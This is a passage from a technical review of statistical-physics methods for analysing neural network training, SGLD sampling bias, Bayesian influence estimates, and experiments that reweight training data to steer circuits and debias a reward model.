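With the penalty, the total response to a constant push is finite for every $a$, and the sharp transition at $a=1$ disappears. But the memory can decay slowly. With $\lambda=0.01$ and a learning rate of 0.001, it takes 100,000 steps to fall to about a third of its initial value, so in a shorter run a penalised model behaves much like one with no penalty. Li and Goldenfeld test the fluctuation-response relation only without the penalty.

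They also argue that the confinement caused by this memory explains why models with more weights than examples can still make good predictions. Their formula gives mixed support for this. If the label noise and the mean squared starting displacement are both 1, increasing $a$ from 2 to 10 lowers the test error from label noise from 2 to 1.11, but raises the error from remembered starting weights from 0.5 to 0.9.

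### What an average over all weights can hide

Both studies average the correlation and the response over all the weights before comparing them. This averaging can hide the differences in temperature between directions that make a covariance misleading.

In the earlier example, two particles sit on separate springs of stiffness 1, with mobility 1 and noise strengths of 1 and 4. Their average correlation is $2.5\,e^{-t}$ and their average integrated response is $1-e^{-t}$. The plot is a straight line with a temperature of 2.5, although the particles have temperatures of 1 and 4. Dividing each particle's variance by 2.5 predicts responses of 0.4 and 1.6, but both are 1. The line is straight because the particles relax at the same rate, so their relative contributions to each average stay constant over time.

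Mignacco and Urbani's worked case is fairly close to this situation. With random inputs like theirs and six examples per weight, the curvature due to the data lies between $(\sqrt6-1)^2\approx2.1$ and $(\sqrt6+1)^2\approx11.9$ if every example contributes. Each step uses a tenth of the examples, so the data contribute between 0.2 and 1.2 to the rate at which the weights return to the minimum. The penalty adds 1 in every direction, so the total is between 1.2 and 2.2. If the noise followed the curvature of the data, the temperatures could differ more than fivefold between directions, and the averaged plot would still look nearly straight.

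With real data the curvatures usually differ far more than this, so the relaxation rates do too. The plot might then bend and reveal the problem. But averaging each weight's response to a force on itself would still miss false cross-responses, in which two weights covary even though a force on one does not move the other.

Han and colleagues checked the steady-state equation for the weight covariance on real data (handwritten digits, letters and small photographs). They trained linear models until the weights pointed in almost exactly the optimal direction, then averaged over tens of thousands of further steps. But they did not measure a response, and they determined the noise matrix only up to a constant factor, so their comparison could not have determined a temperature.

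They came close to a proper test. In a linear model, the inverse of the input covariance matrix gives the final response to a constant force. They had already calculated this inverse to find the best weights, and comparing it with the measured weight covariance would have tested the static relation, direction by direction, on three real datasets.

They cropped the images of digits and letters from 28 to 24 pixels a side because the input covariance matrix was otherwise difficult to invert. Pixels at the edge of such images are almost always blank, so the loss hardly depends on the weights attached to them. Cropping removed 208 of the 784 pixels, and with them many of the flat directions, in which the effect of a push would last longest.

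### Ageing in deep networks

Researchers have measured fluctuations in deep networks in detail, mostly to find out whether training resembles the ageing of a glass. In *Comparing Dynamics*, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018) trained four image classifiers at constant learning rates. The deepest had 18 hidden layers and about 20 million weights. They saved the weights at age $t_w$ and measured the mean squared distance these had moved a time $t$ later.

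At first the loss hardly changed, and this distance did not depend on the network's age. Once the loss began to fall, older networks moved more slowly, which is ageing. The ageing stopped when the loss came close to zero, and the curves for different ages coincided once Baity-Jesi and colleagues divided each by the strength of the gradient noise. They did not run the deepest network long enough to see this last stage.

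The weights had not necessarily reached a steady state when ageing ended. Their motion then looked like diffusion along the bottom of the loss landscape, and diffusing weights keep spreading. One of the networks that aged was of a kind thought to have no barriers between good solutions. Baity-Jesi and colleagues therefore attribute the ageing to a growing number of flat directions, rather than to the barriers often used to explain it in glasses.

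They also cut one network to ten hidden units, too few to fit the data. Its loss levelled off well above zero, and its weights aged much as a glass does. By contrast, Mignacco and Urbani's classifier settles into a steady state when it cannot fit the data. The classifier's loss has only one minimum, whereas the loss of a network with a hidden layer can have many. Mignacco and Urbani expect ageing in such cases, but they expect minibatch noise to interrupt it, as steady deformation interrupts the ageing of a glass.

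Later experiments do not show such an interruption in networks that are too small for their data. Hertz and Tyrcha (2024), in *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks*, trained networks for millions of steps to predict the next chord in Bach's chorales. They corrected the measured displacement for changes in the gradient noise during training. In a network with 30 units per layer, which could not fit the data, the displacement depended only on the ratio of $t$ to $t_w$, so a network twice as old took twice as long to move the same distance. Several spin-glass models behave this way. With 90 units per layer, enough to fit the data, this scaling broke down at about the age when the loss reached its final value. Each of these results comes from a single run.

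The evidence on larger networks is less consistent. *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks* (2024) reports ageing in networks that are too small for their data, stronger ageing in networks with a penalty on the weights, and none in large networks without the penalty. Baity-Jesi and colleagues saw ageing in large networks, but only until the networks had fitted the data, so the two studies may have looked at different stages of training. The penalty also acts differently here than in linear regression, where it makes the effect of a push fade.

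Different parts of a network can also age at different speeds. *Liquid and solid layers in a thermal deep learning machine* (2025) follows each layer of a model network separately and finds that some stay fluid while others are nearly frozen. In such a network, a correlation averaged over all layers mixes fast and slow motion, and a single effective temperature is unlikely to describe both.

None of these experiments measured a response. Ageing shows that the steady-state assumption fails during much of training, but glasses often obey the relation at short times while they age, and measuring displacement alone cannot show whether networks do too. No one seems to have published a measurement of both sides of the relation in a deep network or a language model. A calculation may come before an experiment, because Huang and Deng describe versions of dynamical mean-field theory for very wide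 deep networks that already compute correlation and response functions throughout training, the two quantities the plot requires.

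## Do the samplers used in practice reach equilibrium?

Susceptibilities and Bayesian influence functions come from separate chains of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Like SGD, these chains compute their gradients on minibatches, so they share some of its faults. *Subsampling Error in Stochastic Gradient Langevin Diffusions* (Jin, Liu and Latz) points out that SGLD, unlike many standard sampling algorithms, does not leave the posterior unchanged once it has reached it. The distribution of its samples may therefore differ from the local posterior even after a long run, and a short run may end before the chain has settled.

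### The error for a quadratic loss

Take a single direction in which the average loss has curvature $h$, and let the checkpoint be at the minimum. The loss and the penalty together pull the weight back with a stiffness

$$a=n\beta h+\gamma ,$$

so the local posterior is a Gaussian with variance $1/a$. If $x$ is the distance from the minimum and $\epsilon$ the step size, one step of SGLD is

$$x_{t+1}=\Big(1-\frac{\epsilon a}{2}\Big)x_t+\text{injected noise}+\text{minibatch noise}.$$

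The injected noise has variance $\epsilon$. Let the minibatch noise have variance $r\epsilon$, so that $r$ is the ratio of the two. In a steady state the variance $v$ of $x$ is the same before and after a step, which requires $v=(1-\epsilon a/2)^2v+(1+r)\epsilon$. Solving for $v$ gives

$$v=\frac{1+r}{a\,(1-\epsilon a/4)} .$$

Minibatch noise and the finite step size both make the chain's variance too large. The noise increases it by a factor of $1+r$, and the step size by a factor of $1/(1-\epsilon a/4)$. If $\epsilon a$ exceeds 4, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last and the chain diverges.

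Both errors disappear as the step size goes to zero. If the gradients of single examples have variance $c$ in this direction and each minibatch contains $S$ examples, then

$$r=\frac{\epsilon\,(n\beta)^2c}{4S}.$$

*Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2015) explains that the heating fades as the step size $\epsilon$ shrinks because the minibatch error in a step is proportional to $\epsilon$, while the injected noise is proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$. *Quantifying the mini-batching error in Bayesian inference for Adaptive Langevin dynamics* (2021) notes that the finite-step error is of order $\epsilon$, and that lowering the step size during the run eventually removes the bias. This is slow, because even at the best rate cited in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2018), the error falls as the inverse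 cube root of the number of steps, so reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as many steps. Most practitioners keep the step size constant and accept some bias.

### When minibatch noise dominates

Suppose the gradient noise $c$ equals the curvature $h$, as it does for a probabilistic model that fits its data well. The heating $r$ is then $n\beta/S$ times the finite-step term from the loss, $\epsilon n\beta h/4$. For an ordinary posterior with $\beta=1$, a million examples and minibatches of 500, the heating is 2,000 times as large as the finite-step term. At the setting of Baker and colleagues, $n\beta=30$, the two are equal when the minibatch size is 30.

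Statisticians often set the step size in inverse proportion to the number of examples. If $\epsilon=s/n$ and $\beta=1$, the same formula gives $r=snc/(4S)$, which grows in proportion to $n$, while the finite-step error stays constant. This growth explains a result in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, which proves that the chain's steady-state distribution then departs significantly from the posterior.

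The ratio $r$ also differs between directions because the gradient noise differs. Where $c=h$ and $r$ is large, the stiffness cancels, so the variance is close to $\epsilon n\beta/(4S)$ regardless of the curvature. In those directions, the chain has the same errors as SGD with noise proportional to the curvature. Correlated minibatch noise also adds false covariances, as it does in SGD.

*Identifiable learning of dissipative dynamics* (2025) measures how far SGLD is from equilibrium at a range of batch sizes. As batch size grew, entropy production fell towards zero, and so did the distance between the chain's steady-state distribution and that of the same sampler with full-data gradients. The paper treats irreversibility as a direct diagnostic of sampling bias. This holds for the cases it measured, but irreversibility is not a complete test, because heating can change the variances without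 producing a current. Comparing with a full-data sampler also leaves out the error from finite step size.

### Flat directions and the length of the run

A displacement shrinks by a factor of $1-\epsilon a/2$ per step, so the chain takes about

$$\frac{2}{\epsilon a}$$

steps to relax. In a flat direction, where only the penalty pulls the weight back, this is $2/(\epsilon\gamma)$. Leaving out the two errors above, a chain that starts at the checkpoint has after $t$ steps a variance of about

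$$\frac{1-e^{-\epsilon at}}{a}.$$

If $\epsilon at$ is small, this variance is about $\epsilon t$. The chain is still a random walk, and its variance depends on how long it has run, not on the loss or the penalty. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) warns of an extreme case: too small a step freezes the chain, and the estimated local learning coefficient is near zero.

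The stiffest direction limits the step size, and the softest determines how long the run must be. If the finite-step error in the stiffest direction is to stay below 5%, the number of steps the chain needs to relax in the softest direction is about ten times the ratio of the two stiffnesses. A strong penalty makes sampling easier by lowering this ratio.

The chain also needs this time if the checkpoint is not at a minimum, because it then drifts downhill from its starting point. Until the drift ends, the covariances reflect both drift and fluctuation. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a negative estimate of the local learning coefficient is a sign of this drift, because it means the chain reached a substantial region with lower loss than the checkpoint.

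### Putting in published settings

Baker and colleagues used $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=300$ for their small transformer. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tried four step sizes on an attention head of a similar language model. Combining the two sets of figures does not reproduce either experiment, but it gives an idea of the size of the errors for plain SGLD:

| Step size | Steps for a flat direction to relax | Excess variance in a flat direction, from finite steps | Curvature above which the chain diverges |
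|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 67 | 0.8% | 1,300 |
| 0.0003 | 22 | 2% | 430 |
| 0.001 | 7 | 8% | 120 |
| 0.003 | 2 | 29% | 34 |

With a penalty this strong, even completely flat directions can settle within 100 steps. Heating is also modest in most directions. At a step size of 0.001, with minibatches of 32 and $c=1$, the ratio $r$ is 0.007. The more likely problem with these chains is too few independent draws. Successive draws are correlated, so for estimating a covariance, $T$ steps are equivalent to about $T\epsilon a/2$ independent draws. If each draw comes one step after the last, four chains of 100 draws are equivalent to about 60 independent draws in a flat direction at a step size of 0.001, and only 6 at 0.0001. The standard error of a correlation near zero is then about 0.13 at the larger step size and 0.4 at the smaller. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* gives 200 to 1,000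 draws in each of four to eight chains as typical, and also notes that the effective number of draws matters more than the raw number.

Equilibrium is much harder to reach in the main benchmark of Hitchcock and Hoogland, which uses a million examples, $\beta=1/\log n$ and $\gamma=1$, so that $n\beta$ is about 72,000. Keeping the finite-step error to 5% in a direction with curvature 1 requires a step size of about $2.6\times10^{-6}$. At that step size, a flat direction would need 760,000 steps to relax. The runs had 50,000 steps, after which the variance in the flat direction would have reached only 12% of its target, so no single step size could sample both directions well.

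### A benchmark with known answers

Nobody knows the exact local posterior of a real network, so there is nothing to check a sampler against. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore use deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in turn. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers doesn't change what the network computes, so these networks have many flat directions, as ordinary networks do. But mathematicians have worked out the exact local learning coefficient for deep linear networks, which they haven't done for ordinary ones.

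The coefficient measures how quickly the volume of low-loss weights shrinks as one lowers the permitted excess loss. With $d$ weights it is $d/2$ at an ordinary minimum, where the loss curves in every direction, and smaller at a degenerate one. The usual estimate is

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\langle L_n\rangle-L_n(w^*)\big),$$

the average excess loss along the chain multiplied by $n\beta$. A sampler that explores the neighbourhood of $w^*$ correctly should recover the known value.

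Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers: plain SGLD, two versions that adapt the step size of each weight (RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD), and two that use momentum (SGHMC and SGNHT). They generated 100 problems in each size class, from about 100,000 to 100 million weights, and started one chain per problem exactly at an optimum. They ran each chain for 50,000 steps with minibatches of 500 and discarded the first 90% of the steps.

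Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of the plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. The two adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range, varied less from problem to problem, and more often ranked pairs of networks in the right order. Their advantage was clearest for networks of 1 million and 10 million weights, and smaller for those of 100,000 and 100 million.

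Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend RMSPropSGLD, partly because its failures are easy to notice. When the step size is too large, its estimates become absurd or the computation breaks down, while AdamSGLD gets worse gradually. In the language model, where no exact answer exists, RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves over training, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate estimates with no obvious sign of error.

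RMSPropSGLD divides each weight's step size by the typical size of its recent gradients. Adam does something similar in training, but RMSPropSGLD also scales the injected noise to match, so the noise stays proportional to mobility, as the Einstein relation requires. Weights with small gradients take larger steps and relax sooner. The match is exact only for fixed step sizes. If the step sizes depend on the current weights, the sampler needs an extra drift term, which the published pseudocode leaves out. The omission should matter little if the step sizes change slowly.

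The ranking of the samplers also depended on how degenerate the optimum was. In networks of up to about 10,000 weights, Hitchcock and Hoogland could compute the coefficient at less degenerate optima too. The momentum samplers did best overall in these networks. Both adaptive samplers consistently overestimated the coefficient at the less degenerate optima, and the researchers could not explain why. Plain SGLD was accurate at those optima but underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate ones. Heating would cause an overestimate and incomplete exploration would cause an underestimate, but the experiments do not show what caused either error.

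### What the benchmark leaves open

Existing theorems do not explain why local sampling works. They generally assume that the gradient grows no faster than linearly with distance, but the loss of a deep linear network with $N$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2N$. For example, if a single weight has density proportional to $\exp(-w^4/4)$ and the step size is 0.01, a step from $w=21$ overshoots to about $-25$, the next goes to 56, and the chain diverges. Gaussian noise can eventually carry the chain to any point, including those from which it diverges, so the chain has no steady state. But the target density at $w=20$ is about $e^{-40{,}000}$ times that at the centre, so no realistic run will go there. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the region that a chain explores in practice, its "effective support", as a central open problem.

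A sampler can also get the learning coefficient right and still get covariances wrong. For a quadratic loss with a weak penalty, each curved direction should contribute one half to the coefficient. If heating makes the variance in one direction 20% too large, and the variance in another is 20% too small, the errors cancel in the coefficient but may not cancel in the covariance of two examples' losses, which gives each direction a different weight.

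Flat directions contribute almost nothing to the coefficient, so a chain can pass the benchmark without having reached equilibrium along them. They can strongly affect a susceptibility, though, because moving along a direction that is flat for the training loss may change the loss on code or legal text. Other models can also be more degenerate than deep linear networks. The benchmark is good evidence that these chains capture real local geometry and that adaptive step sizes help, but it tests an average, while the interpretability methods need covariances.

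Later work mostly uses adaptive step sizes. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) both estimate Bayesian influence with RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD. Kreer and colleagues still list SGLD's bias as one of their sources of error and note that the usual convergence guarantees may not hold.

### Samplers with less minibatch noise

Adhikari and colleagues, who measured circulation in SGD, used their finding about shuffled minibatches to build a version of SGLD that draws minibatches without replacement. This removes most of the minibatch noise but leaves the injected noise. In an example with an exactly known posterior, the sampler's distribution approached the posterior orders of magnitude faster than standard SGLD's did as they lowered the learning rate.

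The formula for shuffled SGD suggests why. Shuffling multiplies the minibatch variance by a factor proportional to the square of the step size $\epsilon$. Without shuffling, heating is proportional to $\epsilon$, so with shuffling it is proportional to $\epsilon^3$, and halving the step size reduces it by a factor of eight instead of two. Ignashin and colleagues also found that shuffling strongly reduced the spread between runs of plain SGD.

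Shuffling alone does not remove the finite-step error, so it should help most where $n\beta$ is much larger than the minibatch size, as in ordinary Bayesian inference. *Random Reshuffling for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2025) addresses that setting and describes minibatch error as an addition to the bias that full-data Langevin sampling already has. At $n\beta=30$, heating is usually a smaller problem than the finite-step error, and shuffling would help little.

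*Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (2026) changes the sampler's update step so that minibatch noise affects only the covariances between the updates of different weights, not the variance of each update. The sampler stayed stable in regression and classification problems where SGLD failed, including some where the gradient noise often took extreme values. It may be poorly suited to estimating influence, because at a finite step size the remaining noise can still make two weights covary when they don't covary under the posterior.

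### Comparing the posterior with an isotropic Gaussian

An inaccurate sampler can still produce results that look meaningful. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) used adaptive SGLD to compute susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context in the language model Pythia-14M. They found 510 clusters, most of them easy to interpret. For example, asterisks used for multiplication and asterisks used for italics fall into different clusters, although they are the same token. About half the clusters matched features that another method, the sparse autoencoder, had found in a related model.

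Larger models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, gave only 241 to 358 clusters. Gordon and colleagues suggest harder sampling, noisier distances and a response to more patterns at once as possible reasons. In the larger models, the original clusters were still much more coherent than random sets of tokens, so they are not just sampling noise.

However, coherent clusters do not show that the chain reached the local posterior, because tokens that play similar roles tend to have similar gradients, so their losses rise and fall together under almost any small random change to the weights. The natural control is to sample weights from an isotropic Gaussian around the same checkpoint, which needs no chain and contains no information about the loss. Any structure that disappears under this control depended on the shape of the posterior, and the rest comes from the tokens' loss functions.

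We can calculate what this control discards when the loss is quadratic. If the overall loss has curvature $h$ in some direction, a token's loss has curvature $k$, and the weight has variance $v$, then the covariance of the two losses is $hkv^2/2$. The variance is $1/\gamma$ in every direction under the isotropic Gaussian and $1/(n\beta h+\gamma)$ under the posterior. With $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=300$, a direction with curvature 1 contributes 17% less to the covariance under the posterior than under the Gaussian, and a direction with curvature 100 contributes 121 times less. The two distributions therefore give similar susceptibilities unless directions with curvatures of about 10 or more contribute much of the covariance.

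To leading order, the isotropic Gaussian estimates the influence between two examples as the dot product of their gradients. This estimate had the wrong sign in the two-weight model with noise proportional to the curvature. A chain that is too short gives the same result, because its variance is $\epsilon t$ in every direction. So does a chain with a penalty much stronger than the loss. Agreement with the isotropic control would therefore suggest that the estimates contain little information about curvature, but it would not show whether the sampler or the choice of posterior was responsible.

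### When two correct chains disagree

The definition of the local posterior includes the inverse temperature and the penalty, so *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* defines a susceptibility at a stated value of $n\beta$. Changing $n\beta$ or $\gamma$ should change a well-sampled estimate, but changing the step size should not.

Even the sign can change. Take the same two examples, with gradients $(1,\,0.2)$ and $(1,\,-0.2)$ and curvatures of 1 and 0.01. To leading order, the covariance of their losses is

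$$\frac{1}{n\beta+\gamma}-\frac{0.04}{0.01\,n\beta+\gamma}.$$

With $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=300$ it is $0.0029$, so putting more weight on one example lowers the expected loss on the other. Reducing $\gamma$ to $0.1$ changes it to $-0.067$, and the extra weight then raises that loss. The sign changes at $\gamma\approx0.94$. Both values are exact for their own posteriors, so running longer chains would not make them agree. For a quadratic loss, the sign depends on $\gamma$ and $n\beta$ only through the ratio $\gamma/(n\beta)$. Baker and colleagues used a ratio of 10, while the ratio in the deep linear benchmark was about 0.000014, so success in the benchmark does not show that the transformer's posterior was a good choice.

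*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* varied only the sampler settings on one trained model and found a log-linear relationship between $\gamma$ and the estimated learning coefficient at several step sizes. The quadratic model may explain this, since each direction contributes $\tfrac12\,n\beta h/(n\beta h+\gamma)$ to the estimate, and a stronger penalty therefore suppresses the contribution of every direction whose curvature $h$ is well below $\gamma/(n\beta)$. If the curvatures are spread evenly over many powers of ten, each tenfold increase in $\gamma$ suppresses about the same number of additional directions. The paper concludes that estimates can be compared only if they use the same sampler settings.

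Keeping the settings fixed is not always enough to make absolute influence values comparable between checkpoints, because the posterior also changes with the checkpoint. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* instead compares two versions of a training response under the same local posterior at each checkpoint, then tests whether the difference persists through training.

Kreer and colleagues report that their influence estimates predict the results of retraining about equally well over a wide range of settings. This is reassuring for that task, but individual influences could still change with the settings, because the score measures agreement between predicted and actual effects across many retrained models. Elliott and Murfet compare the local posterior to their simulated magnet stuck in one aligned state. In both cases, the samples describe one region and not the whole distribution. This was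 a failure of the sampler for the magnet but is a deliberate choice for a network, and no test of the sampler can show whether the chosen region is the one that matters when the data change.

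## Do posterior covariances predict the result of retraining?

The most direct test of these methods is to change the data, train again and compare the outcome with what the covariances predicted. Researchers have done this with image classifiers, small language models and a 9-billion-parameter model of human preferences. The covariances usually predicted the direction of the change, but none of the researchers checked the predicted size.

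### The linear datamodelling score

Leaving a single example out of a large dataset often changes a network less than changing the random seed does, and retraining enough times to measure every example's effect would take far too much compute. In 2023 Park and colleagues introduced a test that needs less compute, the linear datamodelling score, which measures how well influence estimates predict the losses of networks trained on random subsets of the data.

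Let $\tau_{ij}$ be the estimated influence of training example $i$ on the loss of query $j$. The prediction for a subset $D$ is the sum of the influences of the examples in it:

$$\hat\ell_j(D)=\sum_{i\in D}\tau_{ij}.$$

One then trains a network on $D$, measures its losses, and computes the rank correlation between the predicted and measured losses. A correlation of 1 means that the two have the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. Kreer and colleagues rank the queries within each subset and average the correlation over 100 subsets.

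The score depends only on the order of the predictions, so it stays the same even if a wrong temperature makes every predicted response too large or too small by the same factor.

Ranking queries within a subset has another weakness, because some queries are harder than others regardless of the training data. If three images have losses of 1, 2 and 3 after every retraining, a method that puts them in this order gets a perfect score, even though the choice of data had no effect. The more common version of the score avoids this problem by ranking the subsets separately for each query.

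Random variation between training runs also limits the score. If it accounts for half the variance in the retrained losses, even a perfect prediction of the average loss reaches a correlation of only about 0.7. Training several networks on each subset and averaging their losses would raise this limit.

### Results for images and text

Kreer and colleagues tested the Bayesian influence function on ResNet-9, an image classifier with about 2 million weights, using the small photographs in CIFAR-10. They compared it mainly with EK-FAC, which approximates the classical influence function by treating each layer's part of the Hessian as a product of two much smaller matrices that are quick to invert. They also tested GradSim, which ignores the Hessian and takes the dot product of two examples' gradients, and TRAK, which compresses the gradients and partly corrects for curvature.

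They retrained the classifier on subsets containing 10 to 70% of the examples under study, with all 10,000 test images as queries, and repeated the procedure with five seeds. The covariance method matched EK-FAC within the margin of error, doing slightly better on small datasets and slightly worse on large ones. Both did better than GradSim and TRAK.

This result does not show that SGD samples from the posterior, because EK-FAC assumes no posterior and did equally well. To leading order, the two methods estimate the same quantity, and both would succeed if retraining simply moved the network to a nearby minimum.

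The scores also varied substantially between seeds, and the methods did well or badly on the same seeds. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either the score is unreliable or influence functions in general miss the true effect of individual examples. The test also compared different stages of training, because they computed the influences on a network trained for eight epochs but trained the comparison networks for only one.

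The covariance method did worse on text. Kreer and colleagues finetuned Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, on 100 random halves of a set of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences. EK-FAC scored 0.221, GradSim 0.198 and the covariance method 0.110, its best result in a wide search over sampler settings. They attribute the low score to the difficulty of sampling from a language model's posterior.

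The quadratic approximation gives this explanation some support. Their penalty was about 62 times $n\beta$, so in directions with curvature well below 62, an accurately sampled covariance should be nearly proportional to GradSim's dot product. It should then have scored about as well as GradSim, but the covariance they measured scored only about half as well. Another possible cause is that their chains varied only the attention weights, while finetuning changed all the weights. Even a perfect sampler would therefore have left out part of the response.

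The covariance method and EK-FAC can even disagree about the sign of an influence. For a picture of a lemon, the covariances imply that training on oranges helps, while EK-FAC implies that it hurts. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be right, because oranges help a network recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell one fruit from another. Retraining without the oranges would show which effect is larger.

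### Speeding up and delaying a circuit

In their first patterning experiment, Wang and Murfet tried to control when the induction circuit forms in a language model with 3 million weights. They multiplied the loss on the tokens most strongly linked to the circuit by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four networks with each factor. According to the linear formula, a factor of 0 should delay or prevent the circuit, and factors of 2 and 4 should make it form sooner.

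The results went in the predicted directions. With a factor of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form, and the heads' susceptibility to repeated sequences was about a tenth of normal. With factors of 2 and 4, the circuit formed earlier and the heads scored higher on a standard test of induction. Normally trained networks usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with a factor of 4 often had three.

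Other measures changed less consistently. In the one network they analysed for each factor, the component that separates induction patterns from other text explained 2.96% of the variance after normal training, but less with a factor of either 0 (0.98%) or 4 (2.16%). Removing the induction tokens also changed the heads' response to numbers, parts of words and opening brackets. The normally trained network had the lowest loss on the original text.

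The experiment is a weak test of the covariances, because a network that is never rewarded for continuing repeated sequences is unlikely to learn to do so. A stronger test would compare the weights computed from covariances with weights from a simple rule, such as doubling the loss on every repeated pair of tokens. In a separate experiment, Wang and Murfet changed a network's internal organisation without computing such weights, by shortening long runs of spaces in the training text. A structure that had sorted spaces by their position in these runs lost its coherence. The covariance method needs to do better than such simple changes to justify the compute it uses, which in the induction experiment was about 500 times that needed to train the network.

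### Steering between two algorithms

The parentheses task is a harder test because the nesting and counting algorithms both fit the training data perfectly. A network's accuracy on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order shows which algorithm it has learned. Accuracy is near 1 if the network checks nesting, since it rejects these strings, and near 0 if it counts, since it accepts them.

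Wang and Murfet looked for training examples with very different susceptibilities in the two kinds of network. Some were correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. Adding such strings should raise the local learning coefficient of the nesting solution and so favour counting. Others had nearly equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Adding those should raise the coefficient of the counting solution and so favour nesting.

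They trained 100 networks on each dataset. The average accuracy was 0.310 with the original data, 0.004 with the almost nested strings and 0.497 with the almost equal ones. Both changes had the intended effect, and all 100 networks trained on the almost nested strings learned to count.

However, the second change did not work as Wang and Murfet had predicted. They expected the almost equal strings to raise the coefficient of the counting solution, but the strings lowered the coefficients of both solutions, with a much larger drop for nesting. The difference between the two still shifted in favour of nesting, as predicted, even though the prediction for each solution was wrong. They suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a linear formula.

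The experiment tests their interpretation of the susceptibilities more than the patterning equation itself. They described what the most extreme examples had in common and generated thousands of new strings to fit that description, rather than applying the calculated weights to the existing examples.

### Debiasing a reward model

*Patterning in Practice* does apply the calculated weights, in a much larger model. This is a reward model, which scores answers to a prompt, and developers use such scores to train chatbots. A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. Because people often prefer the longer answer, these models tend to favour length and elaborate formatting even when the content is wrong.

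The experiment used the language model Gemma 2 9B and about 74,500 preference pairs. RM-Bench, a test of reward models, measures the bias by presenting right and wrong answers in different styles. The right answer is longer or more heavily formatted in the Easy split, the wrong answer is in the Hard split, and the styles match in the Normal split. The researchers aimed for a higher loss on Easy and a lower one on Normal and Hard, calculated a weight for each training pair, and retrained with five seeds.

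| RM-Bench split | Change in loss requested (relative size) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +2 | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal | −1 | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard | −2 | 42.4% | 56.6% |

Results on Easy and Hard changed as intended. Accuracy on Normal fell slightly, although the target was a lower loss there. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test, fell by 1.4 percentage points.

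The largest failure was on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Accuracy on the Easy version of these questions fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced much of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a short refusal. Because the preferred answers were long, patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27. When the researchers reset those weights to 1 and retrained, the fall shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 percentage points, and the gain on Hard remained. A more detailed target, with separate losses for each subject area, nearly eliminated the fall, but the gain on Hard was 10.2 points instead of 14.2, and the score on RewardBench 2 dropped by 4.3 points.

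As a control, the researchers also weighted pairs by length alone. This overcorrected, leaving accuracy higher on Hard than on Easy, and reduced performance on RewardBench 2 much more than using the covariances did. The covariances therefore contain useful information beyond answer length.

The experiment does not confirm the size of the changes that the linear formula predicts. Taken literally, the formula predicts that the Normal loss will fall by about 1. The loss can't go below zero, so it can fall that far only if the model starts out worse than one that gives every answer the same score, which has a loss of 0.69. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers, which is not equivalent to a negative weight. They also tried several targets and reweighting strengths and chose among them using RM-Bench, while also consulting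 RewardBench 2. *Patterning in Practice* accordingly treats linear response as a guide only to the direction of the change.

The same weights also raised Hard accuracy in other models without any new covariances. The gain was 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 13.6 in a 27-billion-parameter one, but only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture. Reusing the weights saves a lot of compute. Their transfer between models also suggests that they reflect the data and the model family more than the local posterior of one checkpoint.

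### Influence changes during training

Patterning applies one fixed reweighting of the data throughout a new run, so it could fail if an example helps at one stage of training and hurts at another. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* predicts such reversals when the posterior shifts from one kind of solution to another.

Suppose the posterior gives probability $p$ to solution $U$ and $1-p$ to solution $V$. Let $a_U$ and $a_V$ be the average losses on one example under the two solutions, and $b_U$ and $b_V$ those on another. The covariance of the two losses is then the average covariance within each solution plus

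$$p(1-p)(a_U-a_V)(b_U-b_V).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the posterior is evenly split and about 0.01 when $p=0.99$. Influence should therefore peak during the shift, most strongly for examples on which the two solutions disagree. The extra term can also reverse the sign of the total. But a local posterior may not show this peak, because a strong penalty can keep the sampler from reaching the second solution.

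The researchers tested these ideas on a two-layer linear network that learned the features of eight living things. The network first learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then one mammal from another. The covariances indicated that training on "dog" at first lowered the loss on "sparrow", because both are animals, but later raised it, as the network began to separate mammals from birds. When the researchers retrained the network, leaving out one item each time, the losses followed a similar pattern.

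They also removed "dog" for only 100 epochs at a time. The effect on "cat" was greatest around epoch 6,000, when the estimated influence of "dog" on "cat" peaked. The critical period for "sparrow" came earlier.

This directly compares posterior response with training response, but the network trained on all the data at every step, so the comparison leaves out the noise that makes SGD differ from a system in equilibrium. The researchers also showed the sampler settings that agreed best with the retraining results. They measured agreement by correlation, which doesn't test the size of the predicted effect either.

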